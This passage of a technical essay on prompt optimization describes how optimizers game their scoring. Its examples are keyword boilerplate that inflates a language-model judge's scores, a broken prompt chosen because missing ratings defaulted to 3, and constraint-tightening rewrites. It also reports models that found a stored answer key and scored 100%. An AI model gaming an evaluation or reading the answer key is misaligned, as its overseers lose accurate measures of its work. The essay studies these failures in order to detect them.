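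A prompt can raise its score by telling the reader model to do something that the scoring method rewards but the user doesn't need. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from contract-review software. The reader model decided whether each clause broke a policy, quoted the offending text and explained its decision. A language-model judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge overweighted certain keywords, and the optimizer found a prompt that made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reader model became no more precise at finding defects.

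Most of Wahi's test sets have fewer than 20 cases. No set that small can produce both percentages, so the two runs probably scored different numbers of explanations. This makes the size of the increase uncertain, but the increase is probably too large to be due to chance.

Rewriting the prompt wouldn't remove this gain. The instruction to use the keywords is part of what the prompt says, so a faithful rewrite has to keep it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap between measured and real performance as

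$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's behavior under a given prompt, $\hat J$ its average score and $J$ the average quality of its work. If every rewrite contains the keyword instruction, the gap is about the same for all of them, and averaging leaves it unchanged. Other readers wouldn't help much either, because any competent model can follow the instruction. A gap does no harm to selection if it is the same for every candidate, but here only the candidates with the boilerplate benefit.

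An exploit can even look perfectly stable. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimizer was improving the instructions for a model that rates code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model stopped returning ratings. The scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer chose the broken prompt. Any rewrite that also failed to produce ratings would get the same 3s, so the flip rate would be zero.

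Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, counted milder exploits using 148 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-5 revised each prompt to help GPT-4o meet the requirements, using either TextGrad or the paper's optimizer, PrefPO, which compares the outputs of two prompts and revises the prompt with the worse output. GPT-4.1 then flagged any prompt that added restrictions beyond the stated requirements.

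| Prompts | Flagged as gaming the evaluation | Passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | None, by selection |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

In one flagged prompt, TextGrad had changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A faithful rewrite would keep the 65, and scoring over rewrites might even favor the change. As an invented example, suppose the number of sentences GPT-4o writes has a standard deviation of eight. If the original prompt produces 52 sentences on average, about 60% of responses pass by reaching 50. If the changed prompt produces 65 on average, 97% pass. If a rewrite of either prompt makes responses three sentences shorter, the pass rate falls to 45% for the original but only to 93% for the changed prompt. The changed prompt has a better mean and worst case, and is less sensitive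 to wording.

Some flagged prompts are not cheats. Someone who needs at least 50 sentences may be happy with 65, and GPT-4.1 flagged one original prompt because it asked for a response in English. No human checked the flags, so the difference between the optimizers is more informative than the percentages. Asking for minimal changes reduced the flags only slightly. Fewer prompts then passed every run, but that drop could be chance.

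These cases call for a better score rather than more rewrites, but improving the judge's instructions may not be enough. Wahi revised the scoring guide for the code-rating model four times, and the model's exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the initial 46.3%. Making the model give its reasons before its rating raised agreement to 51.9%. This gain is weak evidence because it amounts to only three more of the 54 codebases, and another model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

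A measure that the optimizer doesn't use is more promising. In the contract case, precision showed that the reader hadn't improved. Held-out cases scored by the same judge wouldn't have shown this, because the boilerplate would have worked there too. Some exploits also need a different kind of test. When Wahi's models could open stored files, they found the answer key and scored 100% on a set of 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. One case had a faulty answer that no honest analysis would produce, so passing it revealed that the models had used the key, and Wahi now plants such cases.

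### Quirks that several readers share

Rewrites can sometimes catch a quirk that testing on several readers would miss. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) created prompts that look like nonsense but work much like ordinary ones. They had Vicuna 7B write 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, a program then built a new prompt by swapping tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to make those responses as probable as possible. "Name two ways to aerate soil" became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

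These prompts also worked on models from other companies. GPT-4 judged that the response faithfully answered the original instruction for 71% of the nonsense prompts on Vicuna itself, 75% on Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku. An optimizer that averaged scores over the first three models would probably not have rejected them.

Part of this transfer may come from the recognizable words, since a capable model can infer a lot from "aerate soil". But the strange tokens also matter. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token with a marker for unknown text, the output usually changed more than it did for ordinary prompts. They ran this test only on smaller open models, so Gemini Pro and GPT-4 may still have relied on the recognizable words.

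A language model that reworded a nonsense prompt would probably turn it into a normal sentence. Any gain that depended on the strange tokens would then disappear, and a score averaged over rewrites would fall. But if the rewriter guessed the intended instruction, the clean rewrites might score as well as the nonsense. The user should then deploy one of the rewrites, because most of the averaged score would come from them. Nonsense prompts should be rare when a language model writes the candidates, since it usually produces readable text.

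Adding a large reader to a panel of small ones could also expose some quirks that the small ones share. In the Pythia family, nonsense prompts built for a large model worked well on smaller models, but prompts built for a small model transferred less well to larger ones.

More recent models share quirks that paraphrasing is unlikely to remove. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models what to deal with first when one event affects a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged. In one scene, a healthy dog stands in five centimeters of water and an e-book reader falls in beside it. Four human raters chose the object every time. The models chose the person or animal in between 7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 79% (Jev 1.13) of responses.

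Rewording the questions made little difference. The rate changed by three points or less for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, and fell from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev. Li and colleagues don't treat either choice as morally correct. But if an optimizer treated these models' shared answers as correct, it could reward the tendency in every wording, and adding similar models would only make the tendency look better supported. Answers from people would reveal the disagreement.

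### Phrases that the rewriter leaves alone

A rewriter can change many words in a prompt and still keep the ones responsible for its score. Wan and colleagues print three rewrites of the counting prompt described earlier. The rewrites replace several verbs and rearrange the sentences, but all three keep the words "assistant", "objects", "step" and "final". If the original scored well because of the word "step", all three rewrites would share that advantage.

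ATARE may protect such phrases even more, though Wan and colleagues don't test this. It changes the most sensitive parts of a prompt least often, and those can include a lucky phrase as well as an essential rule. In the earlier example of ATARE's weights, the most sensitive of three parts had an 11% chance of being edited. If each of three rewrites changed one part, all three would miss the most sensitive part 70% of the time, compared with 30% if each part were equally likely to be chosen.

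One remedy is to reword each part of the winning prompt in turn, including the format rules, and retest it on the original reader. This test should use a different rewriter from the one used during optimization, because an optimizer can adapt to a fixed rewriter by favoring phrases that the rewriter tends to leave unchanged.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

The opposite fault is a rewrite that changes too much, like the TARE rewrite that dropped the instruction to think step by step. That deletion did no measurable harm, but the rewriter's instructions may lead to others like it. They call for weaker versions and allow the rewriter to remove "a few descriptive words", and deleting a useful instruction is an easy way to do both.

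In the shop's case, such a deletion could change the winner. Candidate A, with the warranty rule, scores 0.8 in any faithful wording, and the seed scores 0.5. If one of A's three rewrites leaves out the warranty rule and scores 0.5, A ties with the seed under worst-case scoring, even though A contains the information the reader needs. A would still win under mean scoring, because its mean over the original and the three rewrites is 0.725.

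Careless rewriting favors vague prompts. If a prompt has five precise conditions and a rewrite omits one, the omission looks like sensitivity to wording, and the optimizer penalizes the prompt for being precise. The seed prompt avoids this penalty because it only lists the three labels and has no special rule for a rewriter to omit.

Format rules are especially easy to damage. In one of Wahi's runs, a revised prompt asked for a "list of findings" instead of a JSON object, a standard structure of named fields. The reader's classifications were correct, but the scoring program couldn't process a list and crashed. The two requests may look almost the same to a person. A rewriter could also change the shop's label "repair" to "fix", and a program that looks for the exact label would mark every such answer wrong.

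Exact numbers can also be content. Wahi's optimizer added rules with specific thresholds, some of which came from real policy. A number can also be overfitted to a few test cases that happened to fail. The rewriter can't distinguish the two, because the rules might be worded identically, so it should keep every number, and overfitting should be checked separately on new cases.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) argues that labeling two texts as paraphrases or not hides which linguistic changes preserved or altered the meaning. The table applies some of Wahle's examples to the shop's prompt.

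| Change | Wahle's example | Possible damage to the shop's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | "Do not postpone" loses "not" | "Do not refund items under warranty" becomes its opposite |
| Broader term | "My chihuahua is sick" becomes "My dog is sick" | "Faulty items under warranty" becomes "faulty items" |
| Different tense | "I went to the party" becomes "I'll go to the party" | "The warranty has expired" becomes "the warranty will expire" |

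The first change is the most dangerous because it reverses the instruction while leaving almost every word in place. A broader term does less harm if the context supplies the missing detail. For example, "my dog" is clear to someone who knows the dog. However, nothing else in the shop's prompt would limit "faulty items" to those under warranty.

Counting shared words wouldn't catch these faults. Wahle's "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words. Wan and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum similarity in meaning, measured by a paraphrase detector or by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of the texts). That filter should accept Wahle's pair, but it may also accept a paraphrase that drops a "not", since the loss may barely change the similarity.

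Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that losing a claim matters more than rephrasing it. They looked for sentences in the models' reasoning saying that living things take priority over property. When they replaced such a sentence with a neutral one of equal length, three Qwen models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often. Paraphrasing the sentence did not produce the same drop.

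This comparison can also separate the effect of what an instruction says from the effect of its wording. In a related test, a model called dots3-note-prev had already stated correctly which side faced the greater harm. It then dealt with that side first in 97.1% of cases. The rate was 91.4% after Li and colleagues paraphrased the earlier statements and 81.5% after they removed the conclusion about risk. The full drop of 15.6 points therefore has two parts:

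$$\underbrace{97.1 - 91.4}_{\text{wording: } 5.7} \;+\; \underbrace{91.4 - 81.5}_{\text{content: } 9.9}$$

An optimizer could make the same comparison for each instruction in its best prompts. If replacing the instruction with a neutral sentence lowers the score but paraphrasing it does not, the instruction probably helps because of its meaning. If paraphrasing lowers the score as much as the neutral sentence does, either the gain came from the wording or the paraphrase lost the meaning, so someone should read the paraphrase to check.

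Rewording a prompt can affect results even when the rewriter tries to preserve the task. Wahle found that models trained on types of paraphrase could reword instructions and improve results by about 6% on average in title writing, text completion and summarization. Some of that gain may come from clearer or more complete instructions, and it is hard to know how much comes from wording alone without checking each rewrite.

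### Checking rewrites before scoring them

Li and colleagues describe a practical check, which they used to test whether their results depended on how they had phrased the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of their 285 questions once. Its instructions listed what had to stay, including the numbers, the physical conditions and the order of the two options, and forbade new hazards or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then judged every rewrite separately on four criteria:

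- It means the same as the original.
- It keeps all the constraints of the task.
- It reads as natural English.
- Its wording is substantially different.

Li and colleagues kept only the 262 rewrites that both judges accepted on every criterion. The fourth criterion matters for an optimizer because a rewrite that hardly changes the text would make any prompt look stable. The researchers read 50 of these 262 rewrites and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the accepted rewrites could still change the meaning.

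The 23 rejected rewrites are 8% of the total, although some may have been rejected for awkward or overly similar wording rather than a changed meaning. At that rate, if faults are independent, a candidate has a 22% chance of getting at least one bad rewrite among three unchecked ones, and a 34% chance among five. Bad rewrites are especially likely to distort a worst-case score, and a rewriter that looks for weaker versions may make more mistakes than Gemini did with its strict instructions.

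The judges never saw how the tested models answered the rewrites. An optimizer should also judge rewrites without using their scores, because discarding the ones that scored badly would remove the evidence of sensitivity that the rewrites are meant to provide.

Checking rewrites adds few calls when the optimizer scores each one on many questions. In the earlier clinical optimizer example, 41 prompts with three rewrites each took 8,200 reader calls. Having two judges check each rewrite would add 246 calls, or 3%. TARE scores each rewrite on only three questions, so checking would add proportionally more. Its 12 steps produce 108 rewrites. Checking them would take 216 judge calls, on top of the roughly 360 reader calls made before validation.
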